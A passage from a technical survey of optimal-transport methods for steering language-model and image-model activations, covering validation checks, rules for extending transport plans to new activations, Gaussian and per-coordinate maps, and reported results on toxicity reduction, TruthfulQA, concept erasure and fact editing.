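The most informative check is to split one class into two halves, keeping all activations from each text in the same half, and fit a map from one half to the other exactly as for the real edit. The correct map leaves every activation where it is, so the average squared distance moved is all error. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 points per half, the exact plan moves points by an average squared distance of about 4,300 or more, while shifting them by the difference in means moves them by 4.6. If the map between the classes moves activations hardly further than the map between the halves, most of its movement is probably noise.

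The transport cost between the two halves of the same split gives a baseline for the cost between one half and an equal number of activations from the other class. The sizes must be equal because the error depends on n. Only the excess over the baseline is evidence that the classes differ. A permutation test checks whether the excess could be due to chance. It pools the two classes, randomly reassigns the class labels to whole texts many times, and recomputes the cost each time.

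Finding no excess does not prove that the classes are the same. Chewi and colleagues explain that tests based on the Wasserstein distance have little power in high dimensions because they test for every possible difference at once. A test that compares only means cannot detect differences in shape, but it is very sensitive to a shift. For steering, this is a reason to compare the means first and then check whether the data support anything more.

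The next step is to apply the fitted map to source texts not used to fit it and compare the results with held-out target texts. The Wasserstein distance is again a noisy measure. Chewi and colleagues describe two alternatives whose errors shrink like $n^{-1/2}$, where $n$ is the sample size. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both sets onto many random lines and averages the one-dimensional distances. The maximum mean discrepancy compares average similarities within and between the sets. If similarities are at most 1, a sample of 2,000 lies on average no more than 0.022 from its own distribution. Both measures are less sensitive to fine differences than the Wasserstein distance, so a good score shows only that no coarse mismatch remains. Comparing the variance of the edited activations with that of the targets also reveals whether the map has collapsed towards the mean.

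A final check is to refit the map on two subsamples that share no texts and apply both versions to the same new activations. In the Gaussian example with 1,000 points per fit, two exact plans extended by nearest neighbours would send an activation to unrelated targets, with a squared distance of about 4,600 between them, compared with about 9 for two mean shifts. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since two heavily blurred maps also agree when both send everything to the target mean. A map deserves some trust if both fits send activations to similar places, it barely moves activations when fitted between two halves of one class, and it matches held-out targets better than a mean shift does.

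## From a solved plan to the edit of a new activation

A transport plan covers only the recorded source activations, so editing a new activation from a running model requires a further rule. These rules differ in storage and speed, but more importantly in how much of the original activation they preserve.

### Nearest-neighbour lookup

If i(h) is the index of the recorded source activation closest to a new activation h, nearest-neighbour lookup sends h to that activation's barycentric projection:

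$$T(h)=n\sum_j P_{i(h)\,j}\,y_j.$$

Khayatan and colleagues edit robot policies this way. A program can compute all n destinations beforehand, so it only has to find the nearest neighbour while the model runs.

The nearest-neighbour rule sends all activations with the same nearest neighbour to the same place, so the destination jumps where the nearest neighbour changes. With the exact plan for the four-point example, 0.49 goes to 2 and 0.51 goes to 4. The rule also discards whatever distinguishes h from its neighbour. In the 2,304-dimensional Gaussian example, it discards nearly everything about h, because a new point lies farther from its nearest neighbour than from the mean.

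Adding the neighbour's displacement to h would preserve the difference between the two:

$$T(h)=h+\big(T(x_{i(h)})-x_{i(h)}\big).$$

This version takes the same compute, but the result is no longer one of the stored destinations. *Statistical Inference for Optimal Transport Maps* (2025) also mentions local smoothing, which removes the jumps by averaging over several nearby recorded points.

### The entropic map

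A Sinkhorn plan comes with a smoother rule. In the row of a source point $x_i$, the share of mass that goes to target $y_j$ is proportional to $e^{(g_j-\|x_i-y_j\|^2)/\varepsilon}$, where the solver has already computed the $g_j$. Nothing prevents a program from putting a new activation in place of $x_i$:

$$T_\varepsilon(h)=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,e^{(g_j-\|h-y_j\|^2)/\varepsilon}}{\sum_j e^{(g_j-\|h-y_j\|^2)/\varepsilon}}.$$

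Pooladian and Niles-Weed (2021) call this the entropic map in *Entropic estimation of optimal transport maps*. At a recorded source activation, it agrees with barycentric projection, provided the solver has converged. They also show that, with the squared Euclidean cost, the map is the gradient of a convex function, as Brenier's theorem would suggest. It is given by $T_\varepsilon(h)=h-\tfrac12\nabla f(h)$, where f(h) is the Sinkhorn row formula evaluated at h.

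For the four-point example the formula simplifies to $3+\tanh((2h-1)/\varepsilon)$, which gives these destinations:

| New activation | Lookup, exact plan | Entropic map, ε = 2 | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.54 | 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2.90 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 3.10 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.99 | 5.5 |

The entropic map's output stays between 2 and 4. *Sinkhorn Based Associative Memory Retrieval Using Spherical Hellinger Kantorovich Dynamics* (2026) notes that in any number of dimensions, the map's values lie in the convex hull of the targets, the set of all their weighted averages. An unusual activation therefore cannot land far outside the target set. But unusual activations get squeezed together at the edge of that set, and the differences between them disappear.

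Pooladian and Niles-Weed compared the entropic map with nearest-neighbour lookup on a smooth map of a cube, averaging over 20 runs. The errors were similar in two dimensions, and the entropic map was more accurate in the higher dimensions they tried, though these were still far fewer than the thousands of coordinates in an activation. With that many coordinates, a small ε can put nearly all the weight on one or two targets, so that the entropic map also becomes a kind of lookup, but among the targets.

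### Displacements of clusters

Abdullaev and colleagues solve a plan between clusters of activations and store one displacement per source cluster. Let $a_i$ be the centre of source cluster i, $p_i$ its share of the source activations, and $D_i$ the vector from $a_i$ to its barycentric projection. A new activation moves by a mixture of these vectors:

$$T(h)=h+\sum_i w_i(h)\,D_i,\qquad w_i(h)=\frac{p_i\,k(h,a_i)}{\sum_l p_l\,k(h,a_l)}.$$

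The kernel k decreases with the distance from h to the centre. The formula starts from a model in which each cluster is a Gaussian, the weight of cluster i is the probability that h came from it, and each pair of clusters has its own affine map. Computing these weights and maps requires covariance matrices, and estimates of those are noisy when the samples are small. Abdullaev and colleagues therefore use a kernel for the weights and assume that paired clusters have the same covariance, which reduces each affine map to a shift.

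Because the rule adds to h rather than replacing it, two activations that receive the same weights stay exactly as far apart as before. This protects information unrelated to the edit, but also prevents the rule from correcting a difference in shape within a cluster.

### A learned potential

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, object that a plan gives no principled destination for an unseen activation. That is a fair criticism of the exact plan, but the entropic map answers it for Sinkhorn plans. Their own solution is to learn a function of the whole space from the dual problem. When the cost is the distance itself and not its square, the lowest transport cost is

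$$W_1=\sup_f\ \Big(\text{mean of } f \text{ on the targets}-\text{mean of } f \text{ on the sources}\Big),$$

where f ranges over functions with slope at most 1. They train a neural network f on this objective and penalise slopes that are too steep. The edit then takes several small steps uphill, $h\leftarrow h+\eta\nabla f(h)$.

With unsquared distances, the potential doesn't determine how far each point should move. In the four-point example, the two matchings tie at an average cost of 2.5, and the best potential has slope 1 everywhere between 0 and 4, so each step moves every point by the same amount. The user has to choose the step size and the number of steps. A potential for the squared cost would give the whole displacement, as f does in the entropic map.

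The following table compares the computational requirements for one layer of Gemma2-2B, with d = 2,304 coordinates, n = m = 2,000 recorded activations per side and k = 32 clusters. W is the number of weights in the potential network.

| Rule | Numbers stored | Multiplications per activation |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | d = 2,304 | 0 |
| Nearest-neighbour lookup | 2nd ≈ 9.2 million | nd ≈ 4.6 million |
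| Entropic map | m(d + 1) ≈ 4.6 million | 2md ≈ 9.2 million |
| Cluster displacements | about 2kd ≈ 147,000 | 2kd ≈ 147,000 |
| Learned potential | W | about 2W per step |

A model with two billion weights performs roughly two billion multiplications per token, so even the entropic map adds only about half a percent to that count at one layer. With 30,000 recorded tokens per side, it would add about 7% per layer, which is a large overhead when the edit covers every layer.

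### Every plan has the same average displacement

Let the source activations have weights $a_i$ and the target activations weights $b_j$, and let P be any plan with these row and column sums. Barycentric projection sends $x_i$ to $T(x_i)=\frac{1}{a_i}\sum_j P_{ij}y_j$. The weighted average displacement is then

$$\sum_i a_i\big(T(x_i)-x_i\big)=\sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}y_j-\sum_i a_ix_i=\sum_j\Big(\sum_i P_{ij}\Big)y_j-m_s=\sum_j b_jy_j-m_s=m_t-m_s.$$

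The weight $a_i$ cancels the division in $T(x_i)$, and the column sums do the rest. Makarov's result for clusters is the case in which the points are cluster centres and the weights are cluster shares. The proof never uses the cost or the optimality of the plan, so it covers exact, blurred and low-rank plans, and bad ones too. In the four-point example the means differ by 2.5:

| Plan | Displacement of 0 | Displacement of 1 | Average |
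|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Sinkhorn, ε = 2 | 2.54 | 2.46 | 2.5 |
| Independent | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Crossed | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

A plan can affect the edit only through how the displacements vary between points, so the difference in means is the right control for any transport edit. If an edit does no better than this control, its plan has not improved it. The amount of variation does not measure the quality of the edit. In the two-point example, the displacements under both the exact and the independent plan differ from their average by half a unit, but the exact plan spreads the points to match the targets, while the independent plan sends both to 3.

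The identity requires correct column sums. If the Sinkhorn algorithm stops after two rounds at ε = 2 and the program then rescales each row, the average displacement is 2.46. It also holds only over the recorded source set. New activations may be distributed differently, and the extension rule may weight them differently. For cluster displacements, Makarov derives the exact departure from the difference in means:

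$$\big(T(h)-h\big)-(m_t-m_s)=\sum_i\big(w_i(h)-p_i\big)D_i.$$

If the weights for h equal the cluster shares, h moves by the difference in means, whatever the plan. How far the weights can differ from the shares depends on the kernel's bandwidth σ. Makarov uses $k(h,a_i)=e^{-\|h-a_i\|^2/(\sigma s)}$, where s is the median squared distance from h to the centres. For two centres whose squared distances from h are at most s, the kernel values differ by a factor of at most $e^{1/\sigma}$, which is 2.7 at σ = 1 and about 22,000 at σ = 0.1. A wide kernel can thus reduce a cluster plan to a constant shift, which Makarov later tested in language models.

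### Interpolation and the scale of the strength

The mixture $(1-\alpha)h+\alpha T(h)$ has a precise meaning in transport theory. The mathematician Robert McCann introduced it in 1997 as a way to move gradually from one distribution to another. If T is the optimal map from μ to ν and $\mu_\alpha$ is the distribution of the mixtures, then

$$W_2(\mu,\mu_\alpha)=\alpha\,W_2(\mu,\nu)\qquad\text{for } 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

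The strength α is therefore the fraction of the distance to the target that each activation moves, and α = 1 gives the target distribution however large the activations are. In the four-point example, α = 0.5 moves the sources to 1 and 2.5. The average squared distance moved is 1.625, a quarter of the 6.5 for the full move, because each source moves half as far.

Adding a multiple λ of a steering vector has no such endpoint. If the vector has length 1, a suitable λ depends on the size of the activations at that layer, so the user must search for it again at each layer and in each model. The difference in means does have a natural unit, since λ = 1 aligns the two means, but it moves every activation by the same amount. At λ = 0.5, the sources in the four-point example move to 1.25 and 2.25, still one unit apart, whereas interpolating halfway increases their spacing to 1.5.

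Values above 1 are possible in either formula. Abdullaev and colleagues multiply their cluster displacement by any real number, and Makarov uses strengths up to 3. Above 1, however, the theory no longer identifies the resulting distribution with anything in the data. Moving an activation half the transport distance also need not produce half the change in the output. Khayatan and colleagues found that full transport controlled the robot's movement but could take the activation so far from the original that the robot failed its task. They therefore chose intermediate values.

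### Gating

Fitting a map from source to target does not constrain it to leave target activations unchanged. In the four-point example, adding the difference in means moves an activation already at 2 to 4.5, and the entropic map with ε = 2 moves it to 3.9. A gate prevents this by editing only the activations that lack the property.

Khayatan and colleagues train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. If the classifier assigns h to the source set, the program applies the interpolated edit. Otherwise, it leaves h unchanged. This gate takes only one dot product per activation, but it makes the edit discontinuous at the classifier's boundary. The classifier also has to assign every activation to one of the two sets, including those that resemble neither.

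*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this last problem with a gate that weakens the edit when the recorded data cover the current prompt poorly. The gate computes a coverage score from the prompt's last token and ranks it against the scores of held-out prompts from the intended task, with higher percentiles meaning worse coverage. The edit keeps its full strength up to a chosen percentile, then weakens linearly, reaching zero for a prompt with worse coverage than every held-out one. If the threshold is the 90th percentile, a prompt at the 95th gets an edit of half strength.

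They also tried a simpler gate, based on distances to the nearest recorded undesired activations, with four steering methods on Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted all four on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. With the gate, accuracy on school mathematics and general knowledge stayed close to the unedited model's, but TruthfulQA scores were 1.8 to 4.5 percentage points lower than with ungated steering. Such a gate seems worth including with any map, at least if the model must also handle unrelated requests.

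### Do averaged destinations look like real activations?

The average of several real activations may not resemble any of them. If the targets formed a ring, a blurred plan would send source activations to the empty middle. The same thing happens in high dimensions without a ring. Almost all points from the 2,304-dimensional Gaussian lie about 48 units from the mean, but the average of two independent points lies about 34 units away, and the average of ten about 15. *Rates of Estimation of Optimal Transport Maps using Plug-in Estimators* (2021) notes that barycentric projection need not be a transport map, so the edited activations may not have the target distribution even on the recorded data.

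Interpolation can cause the same loss when the plan is poor. In the Gaussian example, nearest-neighbour lookup with the exact plan mixes h with an almost unrelated target, so at α = 0.5 the result is again only 34 units from the mean. At α = 1 the result is a recorded activation, but it keeps almost nothing of h.

Dalili and colleagues measured last-token activations in four language models and found that their lengths are fairly uniform, typically varying by only 2.5% to 7.3% of the average at a given layer. Whether later layers perform worse on activations outside the usual region is a separate question. The most direct evidence comes from concept erasure, which removes one attribute from an activation so that a classifier can no longer detect it.

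Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, propose that natural activations lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, of lower dimension than the full space, and that edits along this surface do less damage to other information. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Train a small neural network to predict the concept from the activations, and retrain it every eight rounds.
2. For each activation, find its nearest neighbours among the unedited activations and compute the main directions in which they vary.
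3. Take the gradient of the network's prediction and keep only the part that lies in those directions, with more weight on directions of greater variation.
4. Change the activation's component along the result, but move it by no more than a fixed fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

Tests of the method covered 119 settings: 39 combined 13 language models with three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety), and 80 used image activations with 40 facial attributes. Leakage was the amount by which a fresh classifier's accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common answer. A second classifier measured the damage to a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The reported result for each method was its lowest leakage within a permitted loss of control accuracy.

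Adding the procedure to three earlier erasers lowered their leakage on the language models from between 11.5 and 19.1 points to between 1.5 and 1.8, with at most one point of damage. The comparison that bears on the manifold idea is with a version that takes steps in the full space. Both versions first apply the same simple linear erasers:

| Permitted damage | Leakage, full-space steps | Leakage, steps along the manifold |
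|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.7 (20 of 39 settings) | 1.6 (33 of 39) |
| 3 points | 9.8 (30 of 39) | 0.0 (37 of 39) |
| 5 points | 10.0 (32 of 39) | 0.0 (38 of 39) |
| 10 points | 9.8 (33 of 39) | 0.0 (39 of 39) |

The numbers in brackets are how many settings stayed within the limit, and leakage is averaged over only those settings. The average therefore excludes more failures for full-space steps, yet they still did worse.

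The gap is large, but its cause is less certain than Avitan and colleagues suggest. The full-space version also drops the limit on how far each activation may move and uses one step size for all of them, so some of its damage may come from steps that are too long. A full-space version with the same limit would separate the two explanations. The measurements also come from classifiers, not from text the edited models generated. Avitan and colleagues expect their argument to extend to steering, but they did not test this. The equivalent for a transport edit would be to keep only the part of T(h) − h that follows local directions of variation, which could stop the edit from reaching a target set on a separate part of the surface.

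### Learned flows and bridges

Two methods from 2026 replace the single jump from h to T(h) with a path of several steps. In *Beyond Steering Vector*, Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026) train a neural network that computes a velocity from the current activations and a written description of a concept. The edit follows this velocity for three steps, and the total time of the flow sets the edit's strength. The method uses no source set, transport plan or cost. Instead, they train the network on texts that show each concept, so that the edited language model becomes more likely to produce those texts.

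AxBench uses another language model to score concept use, instruction following and fluency. With Gemma-2-2B, the flow method scored 1.015 out of 2 on concepts absent from its training, compared with 0.762 for describing the concept in the prompt. With the 9B model, the scores were 1.113 and 1.091, too close to show a clear advantage. On concepts in the training set, the transport method of Rodríguez and colleagues scored at most 0.187 with the 2B model, compared with 1.025 for the flow method. This comparison favors the flow method, whose network has 97.6 million trained parameters and learned from about 16,000 concepts. Using one step instead of the standard three lowered the flow method's score from 1.015 to 0.837, so the path itself seems to contribute.

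Dalili and colleagues stay closer to optimal transport by using a Schrödinger bridge, the most likely way for randomly moving particles to get from one distribution to another. Pairing the starting points with endpoints is an entropic transport problem, which they solve with the Sinkhorn algorithm on a sphere, using squared angles as costs. For a new activation, they combine the solver's potentials with a kernel to obtain a direction toward nearby desired activations and away from undesired ones. They move the activation along the sphere in several steps, recomputing the direction at each step, and then restore its original length, which avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes.

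On TruthfulQA, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 43.0% to 68.1%. The best competing method reached 63.5%, and the transport method of Rodríguez and colleagues reached 51.0%. However, the informativeness component fell from 97.6% to 84.9%. The bridge also had the highest average on the other three models, but it led the next method by 0.3 to 1.2 points, which is within the variation between runs. The repeated steps slowed text generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the recorded activations and only two steps reduced the slowdown to 7% but lowered the score by 1.8 points.

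## Experiments with closed-form maps in language and image models

When both distributions have a simple shape, a formula gives the optimal map, so a researcher doesn't need to compute a transport plan. The formula uses only summary statistics, such as means and variances, and applies directly to new activations. It works better when the samples are large enough to estimate those statistics and when the statistics capture more of the difference between the two sets of activations.

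### The optimal map between two Gaussians

Let $\Sigma_s$ and $\Sigma_t$ be the covariance matrices of the source and target distributions. If both distributions are Gaussian, the optimal map for the squared Euclidean cost is

$$T(h)=m_t+A(h-m_s),\qquad A=\Sigma_s^{-1/2}\big(\Sigma_s^{1/2}\Sigma_t\Sigma_s^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Sigma_s^{-1/2}.$$

Multiplying out $A\Sigma_sA$ gives $\Sigma_t$, so the edited activations have the target covariance. $A$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so $T$ is the gradient of a convex function. Any such map that reaches the target distribution is optimal.

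Any matrix of the form $\Sigma_t^{1/2}R\,\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, where R is a rotation, also gives the right covariance. If both covariances are the identity, every rotation of the source set around its centre qualifies, but only the map without any rotation avoids needless movement. The optimal A stretches and squeezes the activations along perpendicular axes. If the two covariances share the same axes, A multiplies each axis by the ratio of the target's standard deviation to the source's. Suppose the source is an ellipse with standard deviations of 3 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, and the target is a disc with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The map divides horizontal distances from the centre by three and doubles vertical ones. The shape term of the transport cost is (3 − 1)² + (0.5 − 1)² = 4.25, and a mean shift alone doesn't reduce it.

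If the covariances are equal, the matrix under the outer square root is $\Sigma_s^2$, so A is the identity and the map reduces to the mean shift. Abdullaev and colleagues regard this as the theoretical justification for difference-in-means steering, which implicitly assumes equal covariances.

In *Representation Surgery*, Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) derive both maps without assuming that activations are Gaussian. They prove that the mean shift has the smallest average squared displacement of any affine map that gives the source set the target's mean. This result extends to non-affine maps, because the average squared displacement is never less than the squared length of the average displacement. They also show that the Gaussian map has the smallest average squared displacement of any affine map that matches both the mean and the covariance. They call this second problem convex in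 their proof, but it isn't, since the average of two different rotations is not a rotation. The result still holds, because choosing the best R in the expression above gives the same matrix. If the activations are not Gaussian, the edited set may still differ from the target in respects other than mean and covariance.

### Estimating a covariance matrix

A covariance matrix in d dimensions has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. Gemma2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so each covariance matrix has 2,655,360 free entries, and the Gaussian map requires two such matrices.

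The formula requires $\Sigma_s^{-1/2}$, which does not exist when there are too few samples. A covariance matrix computed from n activations is nonzero in at most n − 1 independent directions, so 2,000 activations with 2,304 coordinates leave at least 305 directions without any measured variance. With more samples than coordinates, the matrix is invertible but can still be inaccurate. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and a researcher records 23,040 activations, ten per coordinate, the measured variance ranges from about 0.47 to 1.73 depending on the direction.

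The usual remedy is to add a small number ρ to every diagonal entry of both matrices. In directions where neither sample varies, both variances then equal ρ and the map acts as a mean shift. The choice of ρ matters most where one sample varies and the other does not. Suppose the two matrices have the same eigenvectors, and along one of them the target has variance 1 while the source sample has none. The map stretches that direction by a factor of √((1 + ρ)/ρ), which is 10 for ρ = 0.01 and 1.7 for ρ = 0.5. Since ρ has the units of a variance, a suitable value also depends on the scale of the activations.

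Another option is to reduce the number of coordinates. Singh and colleagues used principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, to cut the activations of Llama2-7b from 4,096 coordinates to 768. That lowers the number of free entries from 8.4 million to about 295,000.

### Full covariances in classifiers and text generation

In their main experiment, Singh and colleagues used biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. They recorded final-layer activations from three language models and moved those for male biographies onto those for female ones, using a small neural network with 96.8% accuracy to select which activations to move. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the profession and measured, for each profession, the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised it correctly.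 The table gives the root mean square of this gap over the professions, with the classifier's overall accuracy in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | Mean shift | Gaussian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.155 (79.9%) | 0.141 (79.7%) | 0.093 (78.5%) |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 (67.6%) | 0.094 (67.0%) | 0.070 (66.0%) |
| Llama2-7b | 0.143 (78.6%) | 0.139 (79.7%) | 0.085 (78.3%) |

Once the two means are equal, no linear classifier can recover gender from the activations better than chance. But most of the gap remained in BERT and Llama2 after the mean shift. The covariance correction removed a large part of it and lowered accuracy by about one point. It also broke up the clustering by gender, so that about 52% of an activation's 128 nearest neighbours shared its gender, as expected by chance. But on tweets in two American dialects, the mean shift reduced bias in a sentiment classifier about as much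 as the Gaussian map did.

These tests concern classifiers trained on edited activations. Singh and colleagues also edited the last-layer activations of GPT-2 large while it generated text, moving an activation only if it was closer to the toxic mean than to the non-toxic one. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sampled 25 continuations and recorded the highest toxicity score.

| | Average highest toxicity | Continuations rated toxic | Perplexity |
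|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.39 | 25% | 24.7 |
| Mean shift | 0.33 | 16% | 28.0 |
| Gaussian map | 0.29 | 9% | 30.7 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here a larger GPT-2, so lower values usually mean more fluent text. The Gaussian map reduced toxicity more than the mean shift did, but it also reduced fluency more. A mean shift with a strength above 1 might have produced the same result, so the comparison doesn't establish that the covariance was responsible. Several methods that retrain the model or guide its generation with other models did better, with average highest toxicity as low as 0.21. Singh and colleagues suspect that their maps lost accuracy because they fitted them to the last token of each sentence but applied them at every token.

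### Editing facts with a Gaussian map

In *SAKE*, Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025) use the Gaussian map to change a single fact in a language model, such as the name of the US president. Another language model writes 100 paraphrases of a prompt like "The US president is". The source set consists of the final-layer activations at the last token of these prompts. For the target set, they prefix each prompt with an instruction that leads the model to complete it with the new name. They then fit the map and apply it only to prompts whose embedding lies within a fixed distance of the centre of the paraphrases.

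On the first 2,000 edits of Counterfact, a standard test set, they compared this map with a mean shift under the same gate:

| Model | Map | Correct on the edited prompt | Correct on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | mean shift | 85.05% | 35.45% |
| GPT2-XL | Gaussian map | 97.00% | 84.85% |
| Llama 2-7b | mean shift | 91.05% | 40.73% |
| Llama 2-7b | Gaussian map | 97.70% | 82.03% |

This is the largest advantage over a mean shift in any of the experiments with closed-form maps. ROME, which edits a model's weights, was correct on 73.70% and 68.20% of paraphrases respectively. On Llama 2-7b, though, ROME left 93.48% of unrelated prompts intact, against 85.59%. On questions that combine the new fact with another one, the Gaussian map scored 44.32% and the mean shift 20.79% on Llama 2-7b, but the gap was only 50.00% to 47.85% on GPT2-XL.

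The map works even though one or two hundred activations per side cannot determine covariances with 1.3 million free entries for GPT2-XL or 8.4 million for Llama 2-7b. Scialanga and colleagues stabilise the matrices with ρ = 0.01 for GPT2-XL and ρ = 0.5 for Llama 2-7b. Neither set of activations varies in most directions, so the map acts as a mean shift there. It does more than shift the mean only in the few hundred directions in which the recorded prompts differ from one another.

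A likely explanation is that the map squeezes the source activations together in these directions. All the paraphrases should produce the same name, so losing the differences between them does no harm here, though it would in most other edits. Sending every activation inside the gate to the target mean would test this explanation, but the comparison lacks that control. The edit also acts on the last layer, so no later layer receives an unusual activation.

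### One coordinate at a time

Activation Transport, the method of Rodríguez and colleagues, avoids covariances by giving every coordinate its own map. On a line, matching sorted values in order is optimal. For whole distributions, the same rule reads

$$T(a)=Q_t\big(F_s(a)\big),$$

where $F_s(a)$ is the share of source values below a, and $Q_t(p)$ is the value that a share p of the target values lie below. A value at the 30th percentile of the source thus goes to the 30th percentile of the target.

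Storing two such curves for each of a model's coordinates would take too much memory, so Rodríguez and colleagues replace the map with a straight line. They sort the n source values and the n target values of a coordinate and fit the line $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$ to the sorted pairs by least squares. If $\tilde a^{(i)}$ and $\tilde b^{(i)}$ are the sorted source and target values minus their means $m_a$ and $m_b$, then

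$$\omega=\frac{\sum_i\tilde a^{(i)}\tilde b^{(i)}}{\sum_i(\tilde a^{(i)})^2},\qquad \beta=m_b-\omega m_a.$$

The preprint by Rodríguez and colleagues mistakenly has the target's sum of squares in the denominator of ω. The version published at ICLR in 2025 has the correct formula. In the four-point example, the sources are at 0 and 1 and the targets are at 2 and 4, so the centred values are ±0.5 and ±1. The correct slope is 1/0.5 = 2, and the map sends the sources exactly to 2 and 4. The preprint's formula gives a slope of 1/2, which moves the points closer together, to 2.75 and 3.25.

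The fitted slope equals the Gaussian slope, $\sigma_t/\sigma_s$, multiplied by the correlation between the sorted values. This correlation is at most 1, so the edited values never vary more than the targets, and it equals 1 only if the two distributions have the same shape apart from position and scale. For a source uniform on an interval and a target split equally between two values, the correlation is 0.87 and the edited values have 75% of the target's variance.

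For a layer with 2,304 coordinates, this map has 4,608 parameters, compared with 2,304 for a mean shift. It can be merged into an adjacent linear layer, so the edit adds no computation during generation.

To reduce a property such as toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues edit a coordinate only if its value lies between the smallest and largest source values they recorded. They have no data on where values outside this range should go. To induce a property, they edit every value. Restricting edits to the recorded range makes the map nonlinear, so it can no longer be merged into a linear layer. A new draw from the source distribution falls outside the range of n earlier draws with probability 2/(n + 1), which leaves about 9 of 2,304 coordinates unedited with 500 sentences and about 140 with 32 sentences. The real numbers are probably higher, because the maps are fitted to averages over a sentence's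 tokens, and single tokens vary more than averages.

*GAPS* (2026) develops the idea of deciding separately for each coordinate whether to edit it. It combines a gate based on how well a coordinate separates the two sets with another based on posterior probabilities, and compares them with a simple range gate. Adding such gates to either of two methods that decide token by token preserved or improved the trade-off between removing a concept and keeping perplexity low.

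### Results of Activation Transport

Rodríguez and colleagues compared the affine map with a mean shift, fitting both layer by layer with the same range restriction. To measure toxicity, they gave each model 1,000 prompts known to provoke toxic text and had a classifier label the continuations. They also measured perplexity on Wikipedia sentences and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives averages over five runs, with the standard deviation for toxicity. The classifier-direction shift, an earlier method, adds a constant vector along the direction a linear classifier learns.

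| Model | Edit | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | none | 4.17 ± 0.32% | 13.98 | 53.1% |
| | classifier-direction shift | 0.74 ± 0.18% | 14.90 | 52.6% |
| | mean shift | 0.54 ± 0.44% | 14.21 | 51.6% |
| | affine map | 0.56 ± 0.21% | 14.79 | 51.3% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 5.80% | 9.06 | 65.3% |
| | classifier-direction shift | 1.60 ± 0.22% | 9.48 | 64.7% |
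| | mean shift | 1.38 ± 0.17% | 9.56 | 64.7% |
| | affine map | 1.35 ± 0.39% | 9.56 | 64.5% |

On Gemma2-2B the affine map cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5, the figure the paper emphasises, but the mean shift alone cut it by a factor of 7.7. At these rates only five or six of the 1,000 continuations are toxic, so the two results are practically equal. The mean shift worsened perplexity and MMLU scores slightly less. A language model used as a second judge rated 4.1% of Gemma2-2B's continuations toxic with either edit, down from 13.4%. On Llama3-8B it rated 5.6% toxic with the mean shift and 6.7% with the affine map. Rescaling the coordinates therefore brought no measurable benefit for toxicity, even though Rodríguez and colleagues had found that the spreads of toxic and non-toxic activations differ in Gemma2-2B.

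The methods differed more clearly on concept induction. For each of seven concepts, such as football, cloud and church, the researchers fitted a map from 700 sentences about other things to 700 sentences that contain the concept. They then generated 500 sentences with Gemma2-2B at each strength and asked a language model whether the concept was present. With the affine map, the median probability of a "yes" peaked at 0.87, at a strength of about 1. With the mean shift, the peak came at about 2.5. The classifier-direction shift gave a result similar to the affine map's at a strength of about 5, although its best strength for toxicity on the same model was 8.

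This supports the claim that full transport is a sensible default strength, though a good default matters less to a user who can try several strengths. When fitted to the same data, the mean shift and the affine map move a coordinate by the same average amount at strength 1, so the difference in their results must come from the affine map's rescaling, either directly or through its effect on the maps of later layers.

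On TruthfulQA, both maps worked best at strength 1. The table gives accuracy when exactly one of the answers offered is true.

| Edit | Gemma2-2B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| none | 21.05% | 25.46% |
| classifier-direction shift | 24.53 ± 0.11% | 30.11 ± 0.60% |
| mean shift | 25.07 ± 0.20% | 32.88 ± 0.54% |
| affine map | 26.00 ± 0.32% | 33.22 ± 0.22% |

The test has 817 questions, so the affine map's lead over the mean shift is about eight questions on Gemma2-2B and three on Llama3-8B. Only the Gemma2-2B lead exceeds the variation between runs. When several answers can be true, the affine map led by 1.5 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.5 on Llama3-8B. It lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.6 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.6 on Llama3-8B, slightly more than the mean shift did on both models.

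Rodríguez and colleagues tested the same maps on two image generators, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL and FLUX.1-schnell. To learn a style such as watercolour or cyberpunk, they used 2,048 image captions as the source and the same captions with style words added as the target. (Apple's web summary mentions only 32 prompts per style.) They evaluated the edits on 512 other captions with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text. On Stable Diffusion XL, the affine map at strength 1 raised the share of images in the desired style from about 12% to about 95%, and the images kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. The classifier-direction shift also produced the styles, but its best strength differed between the models (2 on Stable Diffusion XL and 1 on FLUX), and it tended to exaggerate the style and distort the content.

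The experiments also tested the removal of unwanted objects. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when the prompt asks for a picture without one. A map from activations for captions that mention the elephant to activations for captions that don't made the elephant fade gradually as the strength rose from 0 to 1. The classifier-direction shift removed the object only at strengths that destroyed the rest of the picture.

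### Training all layers together

A weakness of fitting the layers in order is that the first layer's map matches the distributions at that layer as well as it can, whether or not this helps at the second. The target examples also pass through the maps already fitted, so later maps are fitted to target activations that earlier edits have moved.

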